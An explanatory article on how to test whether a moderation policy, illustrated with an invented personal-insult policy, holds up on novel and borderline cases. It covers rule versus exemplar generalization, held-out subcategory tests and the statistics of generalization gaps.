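# Testing whether a behavioral category specification holds up on new borderline cases

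## Specifications, classifiers and borderline cases

A behavioral category specification determines which cases count as a certain kind of behavior, such as harassment, spam or medical advice. It consists of a written definition, a set of labeled examples, or both. Companies that run online forums or AI products write specifications to find a behavior among millions of messages so they can block it, count it or send it to a person for review. A written specification given to the people or models that must apply it is called a policy.

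A classifier is a model that labels a case, such as a chat message, as inside or outside a category. A fixed-taxonomy classifier learns its categories in training, and its users cannot redefine them afterwards. A policy-conditioned classifier reads the policy together with each case, so its users can change a category's boundary by editing the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* accompanies a downloadable policy-conditioned model and lists ShieldGemma and Llama Guard among the models with built-in categories.

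People write a specification from the cases they have seen or can imagine, but the classifier also has to label others. People find new ways to insult each other, and old insults appear in settings the writer never considered. A specification holds up if it still yields the right labels for these new cases. This is hard to check because a classifier can score very well on cases like those it was trained on without having learned the category its designers meant.

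### A policy for personal insults

For example, an author might want a policy-conditioned classifier to identify personal insults aimed at another participant in the conversation. OpenAI recommends that the policy have four parts: an instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and four to six short examples near the boundary, with some on each side. OpenAI also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends a way to send ambiguous cases to human review. Early testing favored policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), though the model gives reasonable output with policies of around 10,000.

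*Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) recommends listing what a category excludes before what it includes, since most content falls outside most categories. Willner led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti led civic integrity at Facebook. OpenAI's blank template lists violations first, while its worked example about spam opens with the allowed content. Both guides rest on experience, and neither gives figures for how much the order matters. The invented policy below puts the exclusions first.

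> **Personal insult policy**
>
> **Instruction.** Read the message together with the conversation before it. Return 1 if the message contains a personal insult aimed at another participant. Return 0 if it does not. If the conversation does not show whom the message is about, return R, for review by a person.
>
> **Definitions.**
> *Participant:* anyone who has posted in the conversation.
> *Personal insult:* words that state or imply that a person is stupid, worthless or contemptible.
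>
> **Does not violate (0).**
> - Criticism of what a participant wrote, however harsh, that makes no claim about the participant.
> - An insult aimed at a person or group outside the conversation.
> - A repetition of someone else's insult in order to report it or object to it.
>
> **Violates (1).**
> - Name-calling aimed at a participant.
> - A claim that a participant lacks intelligence or worth.
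> - A comparison that belittles a participant.
>
> **Examples.**
> - "You're an idiot." → 1
> - "That argument is idiotic." → 0
> - "Only an idiot would make that argument," in reply to the participant who made it. → 1
> - "The minister is an idiot," where the minister has not posted. → 0
> - "Stop calling her an idiot." → 0
> - "A goldfish would have followed this thread better than you." → 1

The examples are deliberately close to the boundary. "That argument is idiotic" and "Only an idiot would make that argument" share most of their words but get opposite labels, so a reader who sees both can work out that the label depends on the target of the insult. The definitions are also necessary. Willner and Chakrabarti warn that if a hate-speech policy does not list the groups it protects, a model will often neglect some of them (such as gender) or add others that the author never intended (such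 as hobbyists). Similarly, an insult policy that does not define "participant" would leave it unclear whether insulting the minister counts.

### Novel cases and borderline cases

The term "hard cases" often covers two properties that need different tests. A case is novel if its kind appears neither in the classifier's training data nor among the specification's examples. A case is borderline if a small change in the facts or in the wording of the policy would change its label. A case can have either property without the other. The table is based on a hypothetical classifier trained on labeled forum messages that contained no sarcastic praise or banter.

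| | Clear | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An insult to an absent public figure: "The minister is an idiot." Label 0. | An insult to an argument: "That argument is idiotic." Label 0, a few words away from 1. |
| **Novel** | Sarcastic praise: "What a talent, to read the whole thread and understand none of it." Label 1. | Banter between friends: "You absolute muppet. See you at eight." Label in doubt. |

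Sarcastic praise is new to this classifier, but the policy covers it because the definition includes what words imply, and the remark implies that its target is stupid. A classifier that returns 0 here has made an error it had the information to avoid. Banter is harder to classify under the policy. "You absolute muppet" literally calls a participant stupid, but it doesn't imply that when said between friends. The definition uses the phrase "state or imply" and includes no rule for cases where the literal and implied meanings differ.

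A case can be borderline even when its label is not in doubt. The policy clearly determines the label of "That argument is idiotic", which is borderline only because it is so close to a violation. Some cases are closer to the boundary than others. The label of the remark about the minister would also change if she joined the thread, but that requires a change in the situation, not just a rephrasing.

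Novelty is relative to a particular training set. A large language model's general training text will include plenty of banter, so banter can be novel to the model only in the sense that no banter was labeled for this category in its training data. Someone who cannot inspect the labeled data cannot be sure that a case is novel.

### Why no specification covers everything

Examples alone cannot fix a category. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue number series and passed his teacher's tests up to 1000. Asked to keep adding 2 beyond that, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and thinks he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit "add 2", but they fit equally well a rule of adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. The problem is worse for labeled messages. A hundred unlabeled messages can be labeled in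 2<sup>100</sup> ways, all of them consistent with the six examples in the insult policy. Putting the rule into words does not solve the problem, since someone must still judge what the words require in the next case. Wittgenstein nonetheless calls it a misunderstanding to conclude that a rule determines nothing. Training and shared practice let people go beyond their examples and mostly agree on new cases. He compares a rule to a sign-post, which sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes does not, and says that which of these holds is an empirical question. One can test whether a specification leaves room for doubt.

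In legal theory, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is open to argument. Hart argues that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding penumbra of debatable cases, where logic does not dictate the answer and somebody has to take responsibility for a decision. In his view, a judge handles the penumbra wrongly by picking out some features of a standard vehicle (it runs on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treating them as necessary and sufficient everywhere. That judge must ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles, whatever the rule was for. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reconstructs Hart's debate with Lon Fuller, who attacked the idea of a settled core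 as well. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck in perfect working order, set up in the park as a memorial. Ordinary speakers would call it a vehicle, but as Schauer explains, Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. The insult policy is open to the same objection, because "You're an idiot" is ordinarily its clearest violation but is no longer a clear one when two participants are using the thread to rehearse a play.

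Friedrich Waismann described a further gap that careful drafting cannot close. A word has open texture if some object could turn up for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, reproduce his examples: a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation. He distinguished this from vagueness, which more accurate rules can fix. "Contemptible" in the insult policy is vague, and a longer list of examples would sharpen it. "Participant", defined as "anyone who has posted", looks precise, but its writer was thinking of people, so it is unclear whether the policy covers insults to an automated assistant that has been posting in the thread. The writer can amend the definition, but Shapiro and Roberts point out that some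 open texture can remain. Ben-Yami's *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) faults Waismann for not properly separating semantic points from epistemic ones, that is, the absence of a right answer from people's inability to find it. The same confusion is easy to make with policies, because when two readers label a message differently, the policy may not settle the case, or one of them may have missed a clause.

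### Where a wrong label comes from

Testing a classifier means comparing its labels with reference labels, which the tester takes to be correct. Suppose the classifier returns 0 for "You absolute muppet. See you at eight," and the reference label is 1. The mismatch alone does not show which of three possible causes is responsible.

- **The text may not settle the case.** The policy is silent on affectionate name-calling, so a careful reader could defend either label.
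- **The classifier may not follow the text.** Perhaps it has learned that messages with plans for the evening are harmless, and would return 0 even if the policy had a line that counted all name-calling as insult.
- **The reference label may be wrong.** The person who supplied it may have seen the message without the conversation before it, and taken two friends for strangers.

These problems need different remedies. If a policy is unclear, its author can rewrite it, but retraining the classifier won't make it clearer. If the classifier doesn't follow a clear policy, it needs different training or a different underlying model. If a reference label is wrong, the test set needs correcting, and retraining the classifier to match that label would make the classifier worse.

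The policy text, the classifier and the reference labels need different tests. To find out whether the text settles a case, a tester gives the policy to several competent readers, with no other guidance, and sees whether they agree. There are several ways to test whether the classifier follows the text. The tester can remove a whole part of the category from the training data, such as sarcastic praise, and check whether the classifier still recognizes it. The tester can also build pairs of messages that differ in one relevant detail and have opposite correct labels, or keep the message the same and change the policy to see whether the label changes with it. To check the reference labels, the tester has people with the authority or expertise to decide disputed cases relabel the cases, then measures the agreement with a statistic such as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

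Each of these can introduce errors. A low score on sarcastic praise may mean that the classifier failed, or that the people who labeled the sarcastic messages took half of them for compliments. It therefore makes sense to check the reference labels and the text before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Precision, recall and the random split

Most published scores for classifiers use three quantities. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

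F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If a classifier catches one obvious insult out of every ten insults and flags nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. The ordinary average of those figures is 55%, but F1 is 18%. Testers prefer these measures to plain accuracy because violations are often rare. If one message in ten is an insult, a classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 90% and a recall of zero.

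Developers usually obtain such scores from a random train/test split. They collect labeled cases, shuffle them, train the classifier on most of them (often 80%) and compute the scores on the rest. In an invented example, a forum archive holds 10,000 messages, 1,000 of which are insults. The test portion holds 2,000 messages, including 200 insults. The classifier flags 200 messages, 180 of which are insults, so precision, recall and F1 are all 90%.

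The classifier had never seen the 2,000 test messages, so it cannot have memorized their labels. Its developers can expect it to perform about as well on further messages from the same forum, as long as the forum stays the same, which is what they want to know for many practical purposes.

The F1 score from a random split is weak evidence about novel cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 insults are sarcastic praise. The shuffle sends about 40 to the training portion and 10 to the test portion. If the classifier misses all ten, its F1 is the 90% above. If it had caught all ten, with everything else unchanged, F1 would be 92.7%. Missing every insult of this kind lowers F1 by less than three points, which nobody would notice from the overall score. Catching all ten would not prove much either, since the classifier had 40 others of the same kind to learn from. Rarer kinds add little evidence. If the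 archive contains five messages of some kind, the chance that all five land in the test portion is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 3,000. A kind with a single message lands in the test portion one time in five, but one message hardly changes the score. A random split therefore tests the classifier on new messages but on almost no new kinds of message.

The labels have a similar problem, because the same people usually label both the training and test portions. If they label all banter as insult, the classifier learns to do the same, and its answers are counted as correct on the test.

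The score is also weak evidence about the written policy, because a classifier trained only on labels may never have had the policy as input. OpenAI concedes that traditional classifiers trained on thousands of examples will probably outperform its policy-conditioned model on a given task, and that could well be true on a random split even if the policy is badly written. Policy-conditioned classifiers carry a different risk. Their developers may not train them on the archive, but if they keep rewording the policy until the errors on the test messages disappear, they have fitted the policy to the test set by hand.

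Two classifiers could both score 90% on this forum even if one applies the definition and the other flags any message in which one of a few dozen abusive words appears near "you". Their scores match because those words and insults nearly always occur together in the archive. The classifiers would give different labels to "What a talent, to read the whole thread and understand none of it," and to "You were right to report him for calling me an idiot," but the archive has too few messages like these for the difference to show in the scores.

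## Does the classifier follow a rule or go by resemblance to its examples?

Even two classifiers with the same design and training set can reach the same test score with different boundaries. Training starts from random settings and takes the data in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and changing it alone can move the boundary.

### Equal scores, different boundaries

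D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may still behave differently on other data. In one experiment, they trained five copies of BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy in 20 separate runs, training it further on labeled data to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The 100 models differed only in their random seeds, and all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test.

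The team then gave the models stress tests, which are test sets built to expose particular shortcuts. In the training data, for example, when two sentences share most of their words, the first tends to imply the second, so one stress test used pairs where that pattern fails. Scores varied much more on the stress tests than on the standard test. The standard score also barely predicted which models would do well on the shared-words test (the rank correlation was 0.07).

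The 100 models relied on the shortcut to different degrees. If the training data alone had determined how much they used it, they should have relied on it about equally, so the difference came from the seed. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model and is weak evidence about the method that produced it. A forum that retrains its insult classifier on the same labels therefore has to test it again.

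Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, found the same problem, which they call predictive multiplicity, in classifiers for toxic text. They fine-tuned one model 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. On 34.2% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave conflicting labels. With a second model and a different training set, the figure was 23.9% across 16 versions. Human annotators had labeled some of the disputed texts unanimously.

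Gomez and colleagues overstate the disagreement between versions when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases. The 34.2% figure counts every text on which at least one version differed from the rest, so adding versions can only raise it. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts. On an average disputed text, about 14% of the versions disagreed with the other 86%. Three of the four test sets were also very hard for the reference model, whose accuracy on them was between 58% and 68%. But even on the fourth, where its accuracy reached 83%, at least one version differed from the rest on 28.6% of the texts.

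These numbers show that the boundaries differ, but not what each classifier has learned. To find out, a tester needs cases on which the possible rules give different labels.

### Leaving out one combination

Psychologists who study how people learn categories distinguish two ways of classifying something new. A rule-based learner uses only the fewest features needed to separate the categories. An exemplar-based learner compares the new item with remembered examples on every feature and gives it the label of the examples most similar to it. The two kinds of learner usually assign the same label. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts the psychologists' experiments into a protocol that distinguishes the two in machine learning systems.

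Their illustration uses colored shapes, but the protocol also works for insults. Imagine an archive in which every message belittles somebody. Under the insult policy, the label then depends only on whether the target is a participant. A second feature, whether the message contains an insulting word such as "idiot", has no bearing on the label, because people can belittle each other without one. The two features give four combinations (the messages are invented):

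| | Insulting word | No insulting word |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at a participant** | "You're an idiot." Label 1. | "A goldfish would have followed this thread better than you." Label 1. |
| **Aimed at an outsider** | "The minister is an idiot." Label 0. | "My cat could run the ministry better than the minister." Label 0. |

The tester removes every message like the goldfish remark from the training data and saves it for the test. The tester then trains the classifier from scratch under three conditions, each with a different selection of the other combinations. All three use the same amount of data, half of it with label 1.

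In the cue-conflict condition, the classifier sees only messages like "You're an idiot" and messages like the cat remark. Every violation targets a participant and contains an insulting word, and every permitted message does neither, so the labels fit a rule about targets and a rule about vocabulary equally well. The classifier gives the goldfish remark a 1 if it has learned the target rule and a 0 if it has learned the vocabulary rule. The result shows which feature the classifier learns more easily.

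In the zero-shot condition, the classifier trains on "You're an idiot" and "The minister is an idiot". All the training messages contain an insulting word, so only the target separates the labels. Both kinds of learner should label the goldfish remark 1, the rule-based learner because it uses only the target, and the exemplar-based learner because the remark shares its target with the first message and shares nothing with the second. This baseline condition shows whether the classifier has learned about targets at all.

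The partial-exposure condition includes all three combinations. "Idiot" now appears under both labels, so a rule-based learner can ignore vocabulary, classify the goldfish remark by its target and return 1. For an exemplar-based learner, the goldfish remark resembles "You're an idiot" in its target and the cat remark in its lack of an insulting word. These examples have opposite labels, so the learner is as likely to return 0 as 1. Adding the cat remarks makes this learner worse, even though they are correctly labeled and consistent with the rule.

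The protocol has two measures, both based on accuracy on the held-out combination:

feature bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Feature bias runs from −0.5, when the classifier always follows the irrelevant feature, to 0.5, when it always follows the relevant one. Exemplar bias is zero for a purely rule-based learner and grows the more the extra examples hurt performance.

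### What standard networks did

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measures on models whose behavior they knew in advance. A linear model, which can only learn a simple rule here, had an exemplar bias of zero. A model that predicts from similarity to its training points had a high exemplar bias, and small neural networks fell in between.

They then trained a small text network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews and equally often in both kinds. Accuracy on the held-out combination was 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% in partial exposure, an exemplar bias of 0.54. A purely exemplar-based learner with no preference between the features would have scored about 50% in partial exposure. This network did worse because it also found "film" easier to learn than sentiment. It scored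 19.7% in cue conflict, a feature bias of about −0.3.

Image networks showed the same tendency across six pairs of features, and making the networks wider or deeper made no difference. In one case, the networks had to recognize whether a photograph showed a man, and the held-out combination was blond men. Accuracy on blond men rose from 60.2% to 75.1% when the team deleted the photographs of blond people who were not men.

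Dasgupta and colleagues argue that exemplar bias is more than sensitivity to a misleading correlation, because accuracy returned to nearly the zero-shot level when they trained on other mixtures with the same correlation between the two features. This control is weaker than it looks, because in their design any other mixture with that correlation must include some examples of the held-out combination. That combination made up an eighth of the data in the mixture they used for images, so the comparison may mostly show that the problem shrinks once the classifier sees the missing combination.

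The exemplar-based answer is also not clearly a mistake. In partial exposure, every training message without an insulting word has label 0. A learner that treats the lack of one as a sign of harmlessness fits those labels, and only the written definition contradicts it. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that either kind of generalization can be better, since a rule applied everywhere goes wrong where exceptions are common. "You absolute muppet. See you at eight" satisfies a simple rule about insulting words and participants, but its resemblance to other friendly exchanges may be a better guide. A high exemplar bias is most useful as a warning to expect errors on combinations missing from the training data.

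### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a category from a few labeled examples in its prompt, without further training. Policy-conditioned classifiers receive a policy's examples this way. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues used partial exposure to compare learning from the prompt with learning through training in transformers, the type of network behind current language models (*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, 2022).

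They first trained small transformers on artificial items with fixed labels, so that the models stored the category in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). These models followed the rule on the held-out combination every time. The team then trained other transformers on sequences whose labels kept changing, so a model could answer only by using the labeled items in the sequence. Given labeled examples of three combinations and tested on the fourth, these models split evenly between the two labels that an exemplar-based learner would choose between. Random guessing would sometimes have produced the third available label as well.

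The result for weights doesn't fit well with the film review result, where a network trained on labels was strongly exemplar-based. The architectures differ, and Chan and colleagues built their items so that neither feature was easier to learn. But in real messages, the word "idiot" is much easier to spot than the target of a remark, so fine-tuning on a forum archive doesn't guarantee that the classifier will learn the rule.

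By contrast, large models trained on ordinary language leaned toward the rule when the examples were in the prompt. Chan and colleagues told a model with 70 billion parameters that a red triangle and a red square are each "hib" and a blue square is "fep", then asked about a blue triangle. The color rule gives "fep", while resemblance gives a tie. Since the model might favor color anyway, they compared its answers with those to a control prompt that left out the red square. Including the red square moved the answers toward the rule, and the equivalent test with shape as the relevant feature gave the same result. The effect was weaker at 7 billion parameters and nearly absent at 1 billion. Small transformers also began to follow rules in context after training on sequences that required a rule, but adding layers alone did not help. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like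 patterns, which only larger models pick up.

### Tests on newer language models

More recent work casts doubt on the role of model size. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on a task with a similar missing combination. The prompt defines endings for made-up words: "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". It shows three of the four combinations of size and number, then asks for "big many wug". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the nearest example, "zud-or-um" for "big one zud", writes "wug-or-um". Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

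This matters for written policies because the prompt stated the rule in full, and six models still followed the nearest example. The models' training seems to explain this better than their size does. Yang and colleagues continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter copying model, replacing 3% of the text with documents that define endings and then use them, and the model learned to produce the right form almost every time. They also fine-tuned the original model on exercises that define a label or term and then ask a question that depends on the definition. This raised its accuracy on three text-classification datasets with made-up labels by 3.7 to 17.6 points, but did not improve its performance on the word endings.

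The mix of training text matters for ordinary categories too. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) trained a very small model on invented facts about categories. Repeating a fact on its own made the model worse at adjusting to context, while mixing instances, exceptions and explanations helped.

Larger models still have an advantage on some tests. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used prompts whose examples all had the same answer, or answers that formed a sequence, followed by a question that broke the pattern. OLMo3-7B tended to continue the pattern, while OLMo3-32B did the actual task more often, though its performance could collapse suddenly during training.

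Chan's contrast between weights and prompts has not held up as a general rule. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that large pretrained models can generalize surprisingly narrowly from fine-tuning, and in some cases do better with examples in the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on artificial grammars. For most models, fine-tuning worked better than prompting on new strings from the grammar they had learned. Results from prompts varied widely between models, even within one family. A tester therefore can't tell how a classifier will generalize just from knowing whether it got its examples through fine-tuning or in a prompt.

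None of these experiments tests the three conditions on a moderation category with a leading commercial model, so applying their results to insults is partly guesswork. A large model has also learned a lot about insults before it is given the examples, so it may label the goldfish remark correctly without learning anything from them. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that a model already has the mechanism for following abstract rules before it is given any examples, which seem only to activate it. If policies work similarly, a few examples of insults might activate the everyday concept, which includes insults to absent ministers, instead of the policy's narrower one.

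One way to check whether a classifier goes by resemblance is to compare its labels on the test cases with those of a nearest-neighbor method, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) makes this comparison for language models, using the same examples for both. If a model makes the same errors as the nearest-neighbor method on cases that the definition settles, it is probably relying on resemblance.

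### Choosing examples for a prompt

The cat remark belittles an outsider without using an insulting word, and none of the six examples in the insult policy does that. Five of them contain "idiot" or "idiotic", with both labels among them. The sixth, the goldfish remark, has no insulting word and is labeled 1. The cat remark resembles the goldfish example in its wording and the example about the minister in its target, so a classifier that goes by resemblance could label it either way. The definition determines the correct label, but the word-ending experiment shows that some models copy a nearby example even when the prompt defines the terms.

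The author can fix this by replacing one of the "idiot" examples with the cat remark, labeled 0. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) supports this choice. On two tasks, examples that pointed to a single rule gave higher accuracy than the same number of examples that fitted several rules, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. More "idiot" examples would probably help less than one that separates the word used from its target.

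*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, much like the cue-conflict condition. The models clearly preferred some features over others, such as sentiment over punctuation. Written instructions could shift these preferences, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. An author who wants the target to matter more than the tone should therefore say so in the definition and also include examples in which target and tone point to different labels.

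Adding examples indefinitely won't work either. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), extra examples made little difference to Gemini and GPT-4o-mini on a classification task and made Llama 4 Scout worse. The number of combinations also doubles with each new feature. If the insult policy has to account for whether the writer is quoting someone and whether the participants are joking, there are sixteen combinations. Six examples can't cover them all, so the author has to leave most of them to the definition, and those most need testing.

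## Holding out whole subcategories

A random split rarely leaves a whole kind of message out of the training data, so a tester who wants to see how a classifier handles an unseen kind has to remove it on purpose. Dasgupta and colleagues removed one combination of two features, whereas leave-one-subcategory-out testing removes a whole subcategory, such as every sarcastic insult.

The tester divides the category into subcategories. Insults, for example, might split into name-calling, claims about intelligence or worth, belittling comparisons and sarcastic praise. The tester sets aside some messages from each subcategory for testing and trains one classifier on the rest. The tester then trains a second classifier on the same data without the sarcastic praise, and runs both classifiers on the sarcastic praise in the test set. Doing this for all four subcategories takes five training runs, one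 on the full training data and four that each leave out one subcategory.

The generalization gap for a subcategory k is the difference between the two scores:

gap(k) = score on k's test items with k in training − score on the same items with k left out

A gap near zero means that the classifier learned enough from the other kinds of insult to recognize k. A large gap means that it needed examples of k, even though the definition covers k.

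Leaving out a subcategory also makes the training set smaller, which alone can lower the score. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small safety classifier on 1,000 cases, most of them written out in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. They left out one format at a time. Without the single-agent logs, F1 on a benchmark of agent behavior fell from 66.4 to 62.4. Leaving out the prompts barely changed it (66.2). But the agent logs made up 47% of the training samples and the prompts only 12%, so part of the difference may come from the amount of data. To control for this, the tester can remove an equal number of other insults, chosen at random, from the training data that keeps k. It also makes sense to train each version with several random seeds, since D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed alone can change how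 a model handles unfamiliar cases.

A forum that uses a policy-conditioned classifier may not train anything, but it can run a similar test by deleting examples from the policy. The insult policy's only example of a belittling comparison is the goldfish remark. If deleting that remark lowers recall on belittling comparisons, the classifier was relying on the example as well as on the line that lists such comparisons as violations.

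### Novelty and difficulty

The second training run, which includes the held-out subcategory, is needed because some subcategories are harder to recognize than others. Sarcasm is harder to recognize than name-calling even for a classifier that has trained on both. If a classifier that never trained on sarcasm catches 60% of sarcastic insults and 95% of name-calling, the lack of training on sarcasm therefore doesn't explain the whole 35-point difference.

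Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, show how large such differences can be. They trained an 86-million-parameter classifier to separate safe from unsafe prompts, using WildGuardMix, a dataset that labels each unsafe prompt by topic. With every topic included in training, F1 was 100 on toxic language and 77.4 on stereotypes and discrimination, so the gap of more than 22 points was not caused by a topic being new to the classifier.

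They also removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data and tested again on the same prompts, which gives a generalization gap for each topic:

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 25.1 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 1.0 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | −1.3 |

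Comparing topics would be badly misleading here, because the classifier scored higher on violence, which it had not been trained on, than on stereotypes, which it had. The average gap of about 6 points is also not very useful, since nearly all of it comes from copyright.

Islam and Surdeanu call 62.2 reasonable for an unseen topic, but it may mean that the classifier misses more than half of the copyright violations. WildGuardMix assigns topics to unsafe prompts. If the score for each topic uses only those prompts, false positives are impossible, and an F1 of 62.2 corresponds to a recall of about 45%, down from about 77%. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same weakness with a copyright example, in which a classifier trained on topics such as violence fails to flag a question about downloading Netflix shows without paying. One plausible explanation is that requests to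 copy something look like ordinary requests, whereas violent prompts share vocabulary with many other unsafe prompts.

The zero gap for disinformation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data apparently still included a neighboring topic, misinformation that causes material harm. The classifier could have learned most of what it needed to recognize disinformation from that topic. Four topics were also removed at once, so the gap for copyright may include the effect of losing the other three.

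*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) only compares categories with each other. It measures how often language models trained to refuse harmful requests answer them anyway. The rate was 29.7% for categories that made up less than 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% for the more common ones. Lack of training data may explain the difference, but the rare categories may also contain harder prompts. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the amount of training data for a category and testing on the same prompts.

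### What researchers have left out

Hate speech research has several leave-out tests, because its datasets often record which group a message attacks. *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (2022) follows the one-at-a-time procedure most closely. It trains five versions of GPT-2, each without one of five targets (Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims and women), and tests each on 600 messages about the missing target. However, these models write replies to hate speech rather than classifying it. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) tests classifiers, but it leaves out two targets at a time, such as Muslims and white people, and tests only on those two. It doesn't test a classifier trained on those targets on the same messages, so it gives a score on unseen targets but not the gap caused by leaving them out.

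A hateful message can be new in more ways than its target. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has separate tests for unseen targets; unseen threats, comparisons and opinions; unseen ways of expressing hostility; and messages in which both the target and the threat, comparison or opinion are new. Separate tests would also help with insults, because a classifier might handle a familiar taunt aimed at an automated assistant but fail on an unfamiliar taunt aimed at a person. A single score for "new insults" would hide this difference.

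*ProGuard* (2025) instead removes categories at test time. It deletes half of the categories from the list a model receives, then asks the model whether an unsafe item belongs to one of the remaining categories. Most of the models it tests struggled. This method tests whether a model can tell that a list doesn't cover a case, which is useful for finding gaps in a policy, but the model may have trained on the deleted categories.

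Few studies seem to test moderation classifiers by holding out every harm category in turn. Islam and Surdeanu come closest, but their four topics are too few to show which kinds of harm usually have large gaps.

### An example with standard errors

In an invented example, a tester has 100 sarcastic insults and three classifiers built on the same language model. The first was trained on labeled insults of every kind, and the second on all but the sarcastic ones. The third received only the written definition. Each classifier's recall on the 100 insults has a standard error of √(recall × (1 − recall) / 100).

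| Classifier | Recall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with sarcastic insults | 0.90 | 0.030 |
| Trained without sarcastic insults | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| Given only the definition | 0.82 | 0.038 |

The generalization gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Because both classifiers labeled the same messages, its standard error depends on how often they disagreed. If only the first classifier was right on b messages and only the second was right on c, then for n messages:

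standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose b is 32 and c is 2. The standard error is then √(34 − 9) / 100 = 0.05, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.20 to 0.40. For any b and c consistent with these two recalls, the standard error is at most 0.064, so chance in the choice of messages does not explain the gap.

The third classifier helps explain the gap. It beat the second by 0.22, a difference of at least three standard errors regardless of how their mistakes overlapped. The definition was enough for this language model to recognize most sarcastic insults, but the second classifier, trained on labels for the other kinds, missed many of them. This suggests that the specification is reasonable and that the second classifier fitted its training data too narrowly. If the third classifier had also scored 0.60, the tester would have more reason to suspect that the definition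 lacks enough detail about sarcasm.

The 0.82 recall may not be due entirely to the definition, since a language model has already learned the everyday meaning of "insult". The tester can check by giving the same model only the words "personal insult". If recall stays at 0.82, the definition adds little for this subcategory.

A test of 100 messages is too small to measure the remaining difference of 0.08 between the first and third classifiers precisely. Its standard error is between 0.027 and 0.052, depending on how often the two classifiers disagree. If two classifiers disagree on 15% of messages, measuring a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 240 messages. These calculations assume that the messages are independent, but a hundred insults from ten quarrels contain less information than a hundred from separate threads. The calculations also leave out variation between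 training runs.

### Near-miss negatives

A classifier that flags every message has a recall of 1.0 on sarcastic insults whether or not its training data included them, so its generalization gap is zero. To detect this, the test needs near-miss negatives, which are permitted messages that resemble the held-out subcategory. For sarcastic insults phrased as praise, these could include sincere praise ("What a talent, to read the whole thread and sum it up in three lines") and sarcastic praise of an absent minister.

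The tester should remove messages like these from the training data too. If the tester removes the sarcastic praise but keeps the sincere praise, every compliment left in the training data has label 0, and the classifier may learn that compliments are harmless. The gap would then reflect this misleading pattern as well as novelty.

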